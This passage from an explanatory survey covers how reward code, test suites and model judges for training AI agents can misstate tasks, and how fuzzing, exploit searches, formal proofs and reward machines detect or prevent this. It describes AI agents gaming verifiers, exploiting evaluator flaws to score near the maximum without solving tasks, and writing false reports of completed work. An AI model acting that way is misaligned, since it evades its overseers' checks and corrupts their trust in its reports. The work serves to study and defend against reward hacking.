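Results from the environments that Zhang and colleagues kept show that the filter is weak. In their later evaluation, GPT-4o-mini earned 41 percent of the estimated maximum in a pattern-completion environment, while DeepSeek-V3.1 earned 24 percent and the much stronger GPT-5 earned 22 percent. This environment had passed the filter, so passing may depend on which levels and runs the filter uses.

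In another of these environments, where the agent trades goods and currencies for profit, GPT-5 earned 139 percent of the estimated maximum. The reward code adds every gain in profit but does not subtract later losses. An agent that gains 10, loses 10 and gains 10 again ends with a profit of 10, but code of this kind counts 20.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the excess to a cautious estimate of the maximum rather than a bug. The estimate was too low for the reward as written. But they describe the core objective as maximizing total profit, and by that standard the code has the same fault as a repeatable tier. An over-maximum test would have flagged the environment, but someone would still have to decide whether the estimate or the reward was wrong. The running example avoids this ambiguity because its maximum comes from the text.

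### Wrong solutions in bulk

Fuzzing generates many inputs automatically, often by altering ones that already work. In the running example, a fuzzer could take the 14-step solution and insert between 0 and 10 waiting steps after the agent opens the door. One in eleven of these runs would deliver on step 20 and expose the wrong time check. Purely random actions would almost never expose it, but they would find the exit bug within a few episodes.

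Knowing the right score for each generated run is difficult. One solution is to change a run in a way that should have a known effect on its score. For example, adding a wait that still leaves time to deliver should not change the score, but under per-step tiers it adds 0.5. Another solution is to write the reward code twice and look for runs that the two versions score differently. This works only if the two versions do not contain the same misreading of the task.

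*Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes verifiers for arithmetic answers, for calls to software tools and for short programs. Each altered answer carries a label for whether it is correct, which comes from the way the fuzzer produced it. The study compares deliberately faulty verifiers with stricter versions on the same cases. Over ten runs with different random samples, the faulty verifiers accepted these shares of wrong answers:

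| Type of answer | Wrong answers accepted | One of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83% | Takes the first number anywhere in the answer |
| Tool calls | 87% | Checks that required fields exist but not their values |
| Programs | 56% | Accepts printed text as proof of a correct result |

The stricter versions accepted none. However, the study's author wrote both the faults and the cases that target them, so the percentages do not estimate how often real verifiers fail. The sets of tool calls and programs also contained no correct answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would have done as well on them as the stricter versions.

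The study illustrates this problem with existing software. An open-source checker for mathematical answers accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 contained the right value but not in the required form. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of all 100 answers, while the first could read 90. Both accepted all 40 correct answers. A tool for checking data formats rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them, so the result gives no information about its rules. A useful fuzzing report should therefore include correct answers and count unreadable ones separately.

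The stepwise tests are more useful to someone repairing a verifier. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer reduced wrong acceptances from 83 to 23 percent. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and stricter number matching removed the rest. The study did not train a language model on any of these rewards.

Xiaomi includes wrong solutions in tasks that imitate office work. Agents construct these solutions to look right without solving the task. Extra checks test for unrequested changes to other files or databases, a kind of side effect that Abrich found AppWorld and WorkArena accepted.

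### Reading the specification again

Prepared runs can only test for mistakes their author imagined. Xiaomi's audit of coding tasks instead uses a coding agent's ordinary attempts, four per task. An auditing model then receives the problem statement, the tests, the reference patch, and each attempt's patch, test results and conversation log.

The auditor first states what a correct solution requires and assesses whether the tests cover it. It then judges the four solutions and compares its judgment with the reward. If a rewarded solution looks wrong, the tests may be incomplete. If an unrewarded solution looks correct, the tests may be too strict or the run may have failed for another reason. Xiaomi sends these disagreements for further review instead of assuming the auditor is right.

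This procedure can find errors in both directions. It covers successful attempts as well as failures, so it could also catch a task like the JSON report after one attempt had guessed the field names. The review by Shen and colleagues would have missed such a task.

Four attempts are still a small sample. If 10 percent of attempts would exploit a loophole, there is a 66 percent chance that none of the four does (0.9⁴). At 1 percent, the chance is 96 percent, and the Countdown-Code experiments showed that training can amplify behaviour that starts out that rare. The auditor can still notice the loophole by reading the tests, but if no attempt exploited it, the auditor has no example to confirm it.

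The auditor also sees the tests and the reference patch along with the problem statement, so its reading of the statement is less independent than it could be. An auditor that has seen tests that require a particular name may read that requirement into the statement. Having it state the requirements before it judges the attempts reduces the influence of the reward, but not of the tests or the patch.

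### Searching for exploits

In an adversarial search, a model tries to earn the reward without doing the task. This covers far more behaviour than a prepared set of wrong solutions.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a coding agent that audits whole benchmarks. It maps how the evaluation works and scans the code for eight classes of flaw, including answers the tested agent can access, overly loose text matching, and evaluators that rely on results the tested agent can alter. It also tries to build an exploit that runs through the benchmark's official entry point. BenchJack may read the evaluator's code while searching, but the exploit may use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

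BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced exploits that scored close to 100 percent on nine of them without solving a task. Most flaws affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. The exploits relied mainly on flaws that affected an entire benchmark, particularly poor separation between the agent and the evaluator.

Not all of the 219 flaws are confirmed ways to cheat. Running an exploit confirms the flaws it uses, but Wang and colleagues note that some flaws cannot be exploited on their own. Unneeded internet access, for example, matters only if something useful is online.

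Two related papers searched for exploits one task at a time. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find shortcuts in tasks from five collections of terminal tasks, without showing them the verifiers. They found that 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent, were exploitable. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later reported 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 percent. Both papers count the same 3,632 successful exploits, so the difference probably comes from how they matched exploits to overlapping tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the number of exploitable tasks rose from 13 to 47 out of 89.

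As in Rajan's audit, some attackers pass by doing the task. A language-model judge reviewed the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified 75 percent as exploits. Treating every pass as an exploit would therefore have made a quarter of the alarms false by the judge's own standard. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no errors. Even if those 49 were representative, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent.

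Many of the exploits interfere with the evaluation machinery, but others use a mismatch between the task description and what the verifier checks. In one task, the verifier checked a configuration file for a required setting and accepted it inside a comment, where it had no effect. In another, the agent had to copy a disk image, and the verifier compared the contents without checking that a separate copy existed.

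Failing to find an exploit in an environment is weak evidence that the environment is safe. Xiaomi ran an attacking agent on its environments repeatedly, with repairs between runs, until the agent could no longer exploit any of them. Xiaomi still audited attempts during training because the trained agent might discover shortcuts that the attacker had missed.

### Repair after the search

Rerunning an exploit after patching it is a poor test of the patch. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each of ten benchmarks, and the original exploits almost always stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack on the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. Further rounds of search and repair brought those four below 10 percent, and two of them to zero. The patches did little for benchmarks that ran the agent and the evaluator in the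 same place, because that arrangement was the flaw.

The hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues adds a check that fixes to the verifier don't make it reject correct work. One model attacks the verifier, and another changes the verifier to block the attack. A third then tries to solve the task normally, and the loop keeps the change only if this attempt passes. The loop then repeats with the new verifier, for up to ten rounds. The attacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might discover without seeing the code.

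After these repairs, the success rate of a stronger model's attacks on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks fell from 39.2 to 16.7 percent, but its pass rate on normal attempts also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression. The loop added a comparison with the reference solution's gradients, which blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that had added a standard penalty term to the model.

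On KernelBench, where tasks ask for programs that run quickly on graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues skipped the normal attempt to save time and checked each repair only by replaying the reference solution. The reference solution did not use the loading method shown in the task instructions, so the replay did not reveal that the repairs had accidentally blocked that method. At the end of the loop, no attacks succeeded, but neither did any normal attempts by two strong models. After the researchers showed the repair model some failed solutions and had it relax the checks, 98 and 92 percent of the two models' normal attempts passed, and attacks still failed.

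Zeng and colleagues therefore require every repair to pass three checks. A reviewing model confirms that the repair has not changed what the task means, every stored correct solution has to pass, and a model that has not seen the verifier has to solve the task from scratch. The verifier also runs in a separate environment that receives only the files it needs. The table shows results for attacks by Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than the models that made the repairs.

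| Tasks | Normal attempts that pass, before → after | Attacks that succeed, before → after | Attacks that succeed with the verifier's code, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102) | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53) | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| SETA (155) | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |

An agent in training does not usually see the verifier's code, so the third column is closer to ordinary training than the last. But the agent can still learn about the verifier from its rewards, and the last column shows that an attacker that knows the repaired verifiers well can still exploit most of them.

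The approvals made a large difference. Without them, the loop reduced attacks on Terminal-Bench slightly further, but only 71.2 percent of normal attempts passed. Stored solutions alone were not enough either. One repair accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but left out a file that a new correct solution needed. The fresh attempt exposed the error, and the repair model corrected it. Zeng and colleagues leave to future work whether training on the repaired environments reduces reward hacking.

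Tests cannot detect some mismatches. For example, Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so checking the final state cannot show whether the agent followed the instruction.

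## Can a mismatch be proved, or ruled out by construction?

Running an environment reveals a mismatch only in the runs that someone tries. A proof can cover every run, but it requires both the task description and the reward code in mathematical form, and the task description is written in ordinary language. One strategy is to translate the two separately into formal statements, then prove that they disagree. Another is to write one formal specification of the task and generate both the task description and the reward code from it.

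### Proving that no solution can pass

In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) look for coding tasks in which no program can satisfy both the description and the tests. An agent can earn reward on such a task only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests.

One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asks for a date function to print every year with four digits, so year 1 should become "0001". An altered test expects "001". SpecGuard finds the conflict in four steps:

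1. A language model reads the issue and the codebase, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The specification is itself a short program, which here pads the year with zeros to four digits.
2. Another copy of the model translates the tests into Lean. It records what each test does and what result the test demands, without correcting or judging it.
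3. A third copy writes a connector, which turns each test's scenario into an input for the specification and compares the output with the demanded result. Here it runs the specification on year 1 and compares "0001" with "001".
4. Lean checks a theorem with two parts: the connector covers every test case, and at least one case fails. The specification is a program and the demanded results are fixed values, so Lean can settle the theorem by calculation.

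If f stands for any program, the theorem implies

¬∃f [Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)],

meaning that no program satisfies both the formal specification and the formal tests. The model writes the specification without seeing the tests because it might otherwise copy the error that SpecGuard is supposed to find. If the connector can't represent some test case, SpecGuard usually returns "inconclusive". It can also report a conflict without a full proof if running the specification shows a disagreement.

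Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the issue, and used the unaltered versions to measure false positives. They also took the majority of five verdicts from a model judge that could read the code and run tools. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Method and model | Conflict detected | Conflict proved in Lean | Conflict missed | Inconclusive | False positives |
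|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| Model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | – | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly labeled 8.1 percent of the conflicting tasks sound, compared with 39.8 percent for the judge. But the judge detected slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's rate is lower because it returned "inconclusive" for many tasks that the judge labeled sound, which is useful if someone then inspects those tasks. Holding back every task for which SpecGuard detected a conflict or was inconclusive would catch about 92 percent of the altered tasks, along with about 24 percent of the sound ones.

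Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real test errors from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard detected nine, eight of them with a Lean proof. It classified one task as sound and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

### What the proof leaves unproved

Lean can prove only that the two formal versions disagree, not that either matches the original. An expert examined 60 of the certified conflicts, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3.

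One certificate concerned Matplotlib, a plotting library. The altered test required an error where, according to the issue, the program should save a file. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "fails" without checking the test's expected result. The verdict was right, but Lean would have accepted the same proof for any expected result.

Most mistakes came from this matching step. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and traced 69 percent to the connector, 20 percent to the specification and 8 percent to the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking.

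No automatic check can fully rule out a mismatch. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that a program can compare two formulas, but only the user knows what the text was supposed to mean. Amster, Baker and Henniger (2026) warn in *claimcheck* that a proof of something narrower than the request is worthless and still passes every check.

Researchers have several partial remedies. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) translates the formal version back into words, then asks language models whether each clause in the translation has a counterpart in the original, and vice versa. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses model judges that can run code, so they can usually give a concrete counterexample when they reject a specification.

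Comparing a specification with a human-written one also helps, where one exists. On 187 short programming problems, SpecGuard's specifications were provably equivalent to the human ones for 180. But the human version can also be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found that attempts to prove programs correct sometimes exposed defects that an equivalence check had missed. One recurring defect comes from Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

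SpecGuard also assumes that the description is right. A solver can test part of that assumption by checking the text for contradictions. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates written requirements into logic and uses the solver Z3 to check whether they can all hold at once. In a set of 64 requirements, it found two that were redundant and no contradictions. When the researchers changed one requirement at a time, the audit detected 249 of 256 changes. This kind of audit can show that requirements contradict each other, but not that they omit something the user wanted.

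### Mismatches that create no conflict

A conflict in SpecGuard's sense is an extreme case. Let A be the set of behaviours the text allows and B the set the tests accept. SpecGuard tries to prove that A and B have nothing in common. Most of the mismatches in earlier sections leave an overlap:

| Relation between text and tests | Example | Is there a program or run that satisfies both? | What would prove the mismatch |
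|---|---|---|---|
| The tests accept everything the text allows, and more | Exit test that ignores the package | Yes, delivering the package | A run in B but not in A |
| The tests accept only part of what the text allows | JSON report with unstated field names | Yes, a report that happens to use those names | A solution in A but not in B |
| The tests accept nothing the text allows | Year 1 printed as "001" | No | A proof that A and B do not overlap |

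SpecGuard therefore cannot prove a mismatch when a test suite is merely too weak, because a correct solution satisfies both the text and the tests. Showing that the tests are too weak requires finding a wrong solution that passes them, as the exploit searches do.

Hidden requirements create a different problem. SpecGuard's specification is a program that returns one output for each input, so it has to settle details that the text leaves open. In the JSON task, it might use the name `successfully_archived`. Lean could then prove that this output fails a test for `archived_successfully`. The task is flawed because the test requires one name when the text permits both, but the proof would make it look as if the test contradicts the text.

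Biyani and Dvijotham's results suggest that this can happen. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the issue never mentions. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right answer for these tasks, but SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol certified a conflict in 32 percent of the runs. These counted as correct detections because the tests had been altered. But a test can't contradict an issue that never mentions the behaviour it checks, so the model must have taken the expected behaviour from elsewhere, perhaps from the codebase.

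### Generating every part from one source

Rana and Ivanov, who coined the term artifact drift, try to prevent it by generating all four parts of a task from one program. Their pipeline, Anchor, begins with an expert's description of a business process. An engineer turns that description into a constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the rules they must obey, and the quantity to optimize, such as total spending.

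The pipeline then fills in specific stock levels, prices and deadlines. A solver either rejects the combination or finds a provably optimal plan. Four generators use the solved program to produce the instruction, the starting database, the reference solution and the verifier.

Suppose two customers each order 10 units of a product. The warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The solver works out the lowest cost of buying 15 units. The verifier checks the agent's plan against the rules and compares its cost with that minimum, so the agent can use either supplier. A verifier that compared the agent's orders with those in the reference solution would reject many equally good plans.

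Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and manufacturing. Ten practitioners contributed about 40 hours of interviews and reviews, which produced 29 reusable patterns. The pipeline then generated all 300 tasks in about 11 minutes.

The score is out of 100, with up to 25 points for obeying the task's constraints, 60 for how close the plan comes to the best possible one, and 15 for linking each new record to the customer order it serves. An agent that breaks any constraint gets only partial credit from the first 25 points and none of the other 75, so it can't make up for a missed deadline by saving money. A few serious violations reduce the whole score to zero.

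Four checks test whether the generated parts agree:

- An agent that does nothing should score zero, and did on all 300 tasks.
- The reference solution should get full marks, and did on all 300.
- A language model reads the instruction, database, solution, verifier and constraint program side by side and reports disagreements.
- An alarm goes off if an attempt satisfies every constraint at a better value than the proven optimum. This would mean that the verifier had missed a violation or that the program was wrong. It never happened in 16,159 attempts.

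### When the source is wrong

These checks test only whether the parts agree with one another, so they can all pass even when the constraint program misrepresents the business. Suppose the engineer forgets that a supplier has a minimum order size. The instruction then doesn't mention the minimum, the reference solution doesn't account for it, and the verifier accepts plans that violate it. Replaying the solution still earns full marks, and doing nothing still earns zero. The alarm doesn't go off either, because the supposedly optimal plan already benefits from the omission.

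The program can also be right while the instruction is wrong. Suppose the program requires delivery before the 10th, but the instruction generator writes "by the 10th". An agent that delivers on the 10th follows the instruction but fails. Replaying a solution can't reveal this error, because it doesn't involve reading the instruction. Of the four checks, only the language model's comparison examines the wording directly.

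ERP-Bench complicates this further by leaving some rules out of the instruction. These rules appear only in notes on customer or vendor records, as they might in a real company, so the verifier has to agree with both the instruction and the notes in the database.

Generating tasks from one source makes errors easier to repair, because correcting the program or a generator corrects every task built from it. But one error can also affect all of those tasks. The method suits only work that people can express as rules and measurable goals, which excludes negotiation and persuasion.

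When nobody can write a task as a constraint program, an existing standard can serve as a looser common source for the instruction and the verifier. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built 69 long programming tasks this way. In one, the agent extends an interpreter for the language Lua from version 5.1 to 5.5. Each instruction refers to the official specification, and the verifier runs the official tests. Experts then compared every instruction with its verifier, since nothing generates the two automatically.

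A common source doesn't stop an agent from exploiting how the verifier measures success. In another of these tasks, the agent had to speed up encryption code. An early version of the verifier timed the code on repeated inputs, so a program that stored its earlier answers appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

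### Rewards that need memory

Anchor's verifier checks only the final database, which is enough when the task concerns the final result. In the running example, opening the door counts even if the agent later closes it, so the reward code must record what happened. It uses the variable `level` to do this.

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks no such reward exists. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, better than all others.

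A smaller example shows why. Take two states, X and Y, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent visits both states whatever it does. It should choose a different action in each state, and either arrangement is fine. If "1 in X, 2 in Y" and "2 in X, 1 in Y" are both optimal, then the two actions must be equally good in X and equally good in Y. Choosing action 1 in both states is then optimal too, which the task forbids.

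Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. It requires a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, so it can't start from an instruction in words. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later showed that almost no tasks in three further classes, including tasks with several objectives, can be expressed by a single Markov reward.

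The reward code can solve the problem of direction by storing the agent's first move and penalizing every later move in a different direction.

### Reward machines

A reward machine gives reward code a small, explicit memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of machine states, with rules for moving between them and for how much reward each move pays. A separate program, the labelling function L, reports which relevant events have just occurred, such as "the agent reached the office". If the machine is in state u and the agent's action a changes the environment from s to s′, then

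u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)),

where δᵤ gives the machine's next state and δᵣ gives the reward.

In their example, an agent has to deliver coffee to an office. The machine begins in a state where reaching the office gives no reward. Picking up coffee moves it to a second state, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The reward depends on history if the state includes only the building, but it is Markov if the state includes both the building and the machine. The agent therefore also needs to observe the machine's state.

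The running example needs four machine states: `none`, `key`, `door` and `end`. The machine starts in `none` and, after each action, follows the first row that applies:

| Condition | Before step 20 | On step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is on the exit with the package | Go to `end`, reward 1.0 | Go to `end`, reward 1.0 |
| The door is open, or the machine is in `door` | Go to `door`, reward 0 | Go to `end`, reward 0.5 |
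| The agent holds the key, or the machine is in `key` | Go to `key`, reward 0 | Go to `end`, reward 0.2 |
| None of these | Stay in `none`, reward 0 | Go to `end`, reward 0 |

Only a move to `end` can give reward, and each episode has one such move, so the agent can't add up rewards from different tiers, collect reward on every step, or collect it again by reopening the door. A delivery on step 20 gets a reward of 1.0 because delivery comes first in the table. No move leaves `end`, so the agent can't collect reward after the episode is over. `reset` only has to put the machine back in `none`.

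It is still possible to write a bad machine in this format. For example, changing the reward for staying in `door` from 0 to 0.5 would bring back per-step tiers. The advantage over ordinary code is that a program can inspect the whole machine. It can search for loops that give a positive reward, which would reveal both per-step and repeatable tiers. If there are none, it can calculate the largest total reward any run could receive and compare it with the stated maximum of 1.0, which would reveal cumulative tiers without running the environment.

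A program can also prove that two reward machines always give the same rewards, or else find a sequence of events on which they differ, such as a delivery on step 20. If two people independently turn the text into machines with four states each, the program has at most 16 pairs of states to examine. It follows every combination of events from the starting pair and looks for one that the two machines reward differently. The sequence it returns may be impossible in the environment, so a reported difference can be harmless.

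Reward machines have limited memory and can't count without a bound, so they couldn't express a rule that gives reward only if the agent returns as many keys as it borrowed, however many that is. They can count to a fixed limit of 20 steps, but this would take a separate state for each step and level. The table avoids this by using a signal from the environment when step 20 arrives.

### Errors in the labels

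None of this removes the faulty delivery test. If the labelling function reports a delivery whenever the agent stands on the exit, then even with a correct table the machine gives a reward of 1.0 for waiting on step 1, because its input is wrong.

Experiments with generated reward machines also suggest that the labels are the weaker part. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write machines for 12 instructions, such as visiting coloured objects in a given order. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine gave the same reward as an expert's machine for every sequence of events, and the other six machines were malformed. None of the instructions included partial credit like that in the running example, so this doesn't show that the model would handle "only the highest level reached counts" as reliably.

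For training, Parac and colleagues used the expert's machines and had a vision-language model label the events from images. One task required a robot to close a drawer and a window and lock both. The trained robot succeeded 53 percent of the time with the model's labels and 97 percent with correct ones, because the model had trouble recognizing when the drawer and window were closed. On the other 11 tasks, success rates were about the same with either set of labels.

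A solver can check conditions written as code. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write the conditions for each subtask of a longer task, along with conditions for being near the relevant object. They then used the solver Z3 to search a formal model of the environment for violations of certain requirements. One requirement was that any run that completes the whole task must also have completed each subtask. Another was that some runs must exist in which a subtask stays incomplete, which rules out a condition that is always true.

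In a grid world with locked rooms, the language model first defined "door opened" as the door's state being "open". Z3 found that this condition could not stay true throughout a successful run, because the environment reports the door's state as −1 when the agent stands in the doorway and hides the door. The language model added that case and the condition passed. In a robot-arm task, Z3 found a run in which the block reached its target before the gripper counted as near it, and the language model corrected the distance.

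Each of these checks took less than ten minutes. The guarantee covers only runs up to a fixed length and only the requirements that the researchers wrote down. The formal model matches the grid worlds exactly, but it simplifies the physics of the robot-arm tasks, so a condition that Z3 has verified for those tasks could still fail during training.

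## Is it better to leave the reward rule in words and let a model judge?

Reward code can misstate a task because someone has to translate the task into a program. An alternative is to keep the scoring rule in words and have a language model, the judge, score each attempt. The rule is often a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks.

A rule written in words can express requirements that are hard to code. A program can easily confirm that a customer-service agent sent an email, but not that the email explains a refusal correctly. People who can't program can also read a worded rule and object to it. But code gives the same result the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets people or programs inspect it line by line.

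### The argument for dropping reward code

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that hand-designed numerical rewards are becoming obsolete, especially for teams of agents, where it is hard to tell whose action deserves the credit. It claims that objectives written in words preserve more of the designer's meaning than a weighted sum does, that a language model can revise them as the agents' behaviour changes, and that people can understand what they are approving.

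However, much of the proposal still relies on reward code. A language model turns the description into a reward function, as in Eureka and Text2Reward, and the agents train on that function, so the translation from words to code can still go wrong. Su and colleagues also point to the success of training reasoning models on verifiable rewards. But those rewards usually come from programs that check a mathematical answer or run tests, so this success is better evidence for writing rewards in code than for leaving them in words.

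The claim about readability is plausible but untested. Su and colleagues propose five experiments but report no results from them. In one, 60 participants would each work with a specification in Python (about 20 lines) and one in text (about two sentences), and predict from each what the agent will do. A short text may be easy to read without making clear what the agent will do. Su and colleagues concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way, or actively helping.

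### A judge for the running example

Suppose a judge reads the scoring rule and a full record of the episode, then gives one score at the end. The sentence "Only the highest level reached counts, once" rules out adding the tiers. The judge should also recognize that an agent waiting on the exit tile has delivered nothing, and the designer doesn't have to remember to include a `door_paid` flag.

Some of the old errors remain possible, because a program still controls when the judge is called and how its score is used. If the program calls the judge at every step and adds up the scores, an agent that waits at the open door collects 0.5 per step. The learning algorithm can still mishandle the time limit.

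The judge adds errors of its own. It may miscount the steps. If it is given only the final image, it can't determine whether the agent ever held the key. If the agent can write messages, it may report a delivery that never happened, and the judge may accept the claim as true.

Even small inconsistencies in a judge's scores can affect training. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group stop at the open door. Correct code gives each 0.5, so the agent learns nothing from the group. If a judge gives one attempt 0.55 and the rest 0.5, that attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65. It would be the same if the judge had given it 1.0, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the difference. Random inconsistencies favour different behaviour each time and tend to average out, but a judge that regularly scores confident reports slightly higher will teach the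 agent to write them.

### What the judge can see

A judge that reads only the agent's final response has little basis for spotting a false report. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues tested this in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) on 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs, each with one clean run and one containing an inserted fault, such as a fabricated claim. The response-only judge flagged 51 percent of the faulty runs and 68 percent of the clean ones, so a run it flagged was more likely to be clean than faulty.

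Their own verifier, Sauron, used the same language model and flagged 97 percent of the faulty runs and 2 percent of the clean ones. Sauron searches both the record of the agent's actions and the final state, and a separate step checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. When the researchers gave the simpler judge the full record of actions, it improved to flagging 84 percent of the faulty runs and 13 percent of the clean ones, but it still did very badly on runs where the agent's claims contradicted the final state.

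Even with better evidence, a model judge can interpret a criterion differently from a person. Sauron's verdicts differed from human verdicts on 65 of 2,586 criteria. All but three of these differences were about how to interpret the criterion, and Sauron's interpretation was usually stricter. Sanayei and colleagues did not train an agent on these verdicts.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking agents that operate phones and computers. The first was a vision-language judge that was given the instruction and the final screenshot. The second was a verifier program that a model wrote for each task, with full access to the device. The third was the paper's own method, which explores the device before setting what to check. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives accuracy, with the false-positive rate in parentheses.

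| Environment | Judge with final screenshot | Generated verifier | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 78.4% (15.4%) | 82.4% (16.9%) | 90.5% (7.7%) |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 73.4% (27.9%) | 75.9% (25.9%) | 79.5% (13.9%) |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% (24.8%) | 76.9% (21.7%) | 86.4% (5.4%) |

The generated code was more accurate than the judge in every environment, but only by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Some of the generated scripts looked for the application's data in the wrong place. VeriCUA avoids this by inspecting folders and databases first, then writing a rubric from the instruction and what it has found. The rubric may list a file's location as a place to look, but may not require the file to be there unless the instruction names that location.

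VeriCUA then gathers evidence with both code and screenshots. It can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but the message can't by itself satisfy a requirement. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent had to record one video but recorded three. The judge and the generated verifier both passed the run, but the phone's media store showed the extra clips.

Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. A requirement counts as met after one confirmation from stored data, and as unmet after two separate checks refute it. The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

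VeriCUA abstained on 18 to 30 percent of runs, and the table counts these abstentions as failures. This lowers the false-positive rate, much as SpecGuard's "inconclusive" verdicts reduced the number of flawed tasks it called sound, but it also withholds reward from correct work. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA accepted 60.0 percent of the successful runs, while the generated verifier accepted 72.5 percent.

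The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of code, because VeriCUA also has more information and uses more computation. On AndroidWorld, it used about 39,000 tokens per run, compared with 16,000 for the generated verifier. In a narrower test of what code contributes, VeriCUA decided 45 percent of AndroidWorld runs when it could inspect only the screen, and 82 percent when Sun and colleagues also let it read stored data through code. It produced three false positives in each case.

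Accuracy here means agreement with each benchmark's official checker, which is itself a program. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld to mistakes in the benchmark's checker.

### Training on code, a judge, or both

A more accurate verdict should make a better reward, but this has to be tested in training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, using Agent World Model, a pipeline that generates synthetic applications backed by databases. For each task, a language model writes code that extracts the relevant changes between the database before the attempt and after it. The model also writes criteria for success and failure in words. The judge, GPT-5, reads the extracted changes, the criteria and the record of the attempt. A completed task earns 1.0, a partly completed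 one earns 0.1, and any other attempt that ends normally earns 0.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with this combined reward, with a judge that read only the record of the attempt, and with code alone. They tested the models on BFCLv3, a benchmark of function calls, and on τ²-bench. The table shows the percentage correct on each.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Judge only | Code only | Code and judge |
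|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 billion, τ²-bench | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 8 billion, BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 8 billion, τ²-bench | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 14 billion, BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| 14 billion, τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

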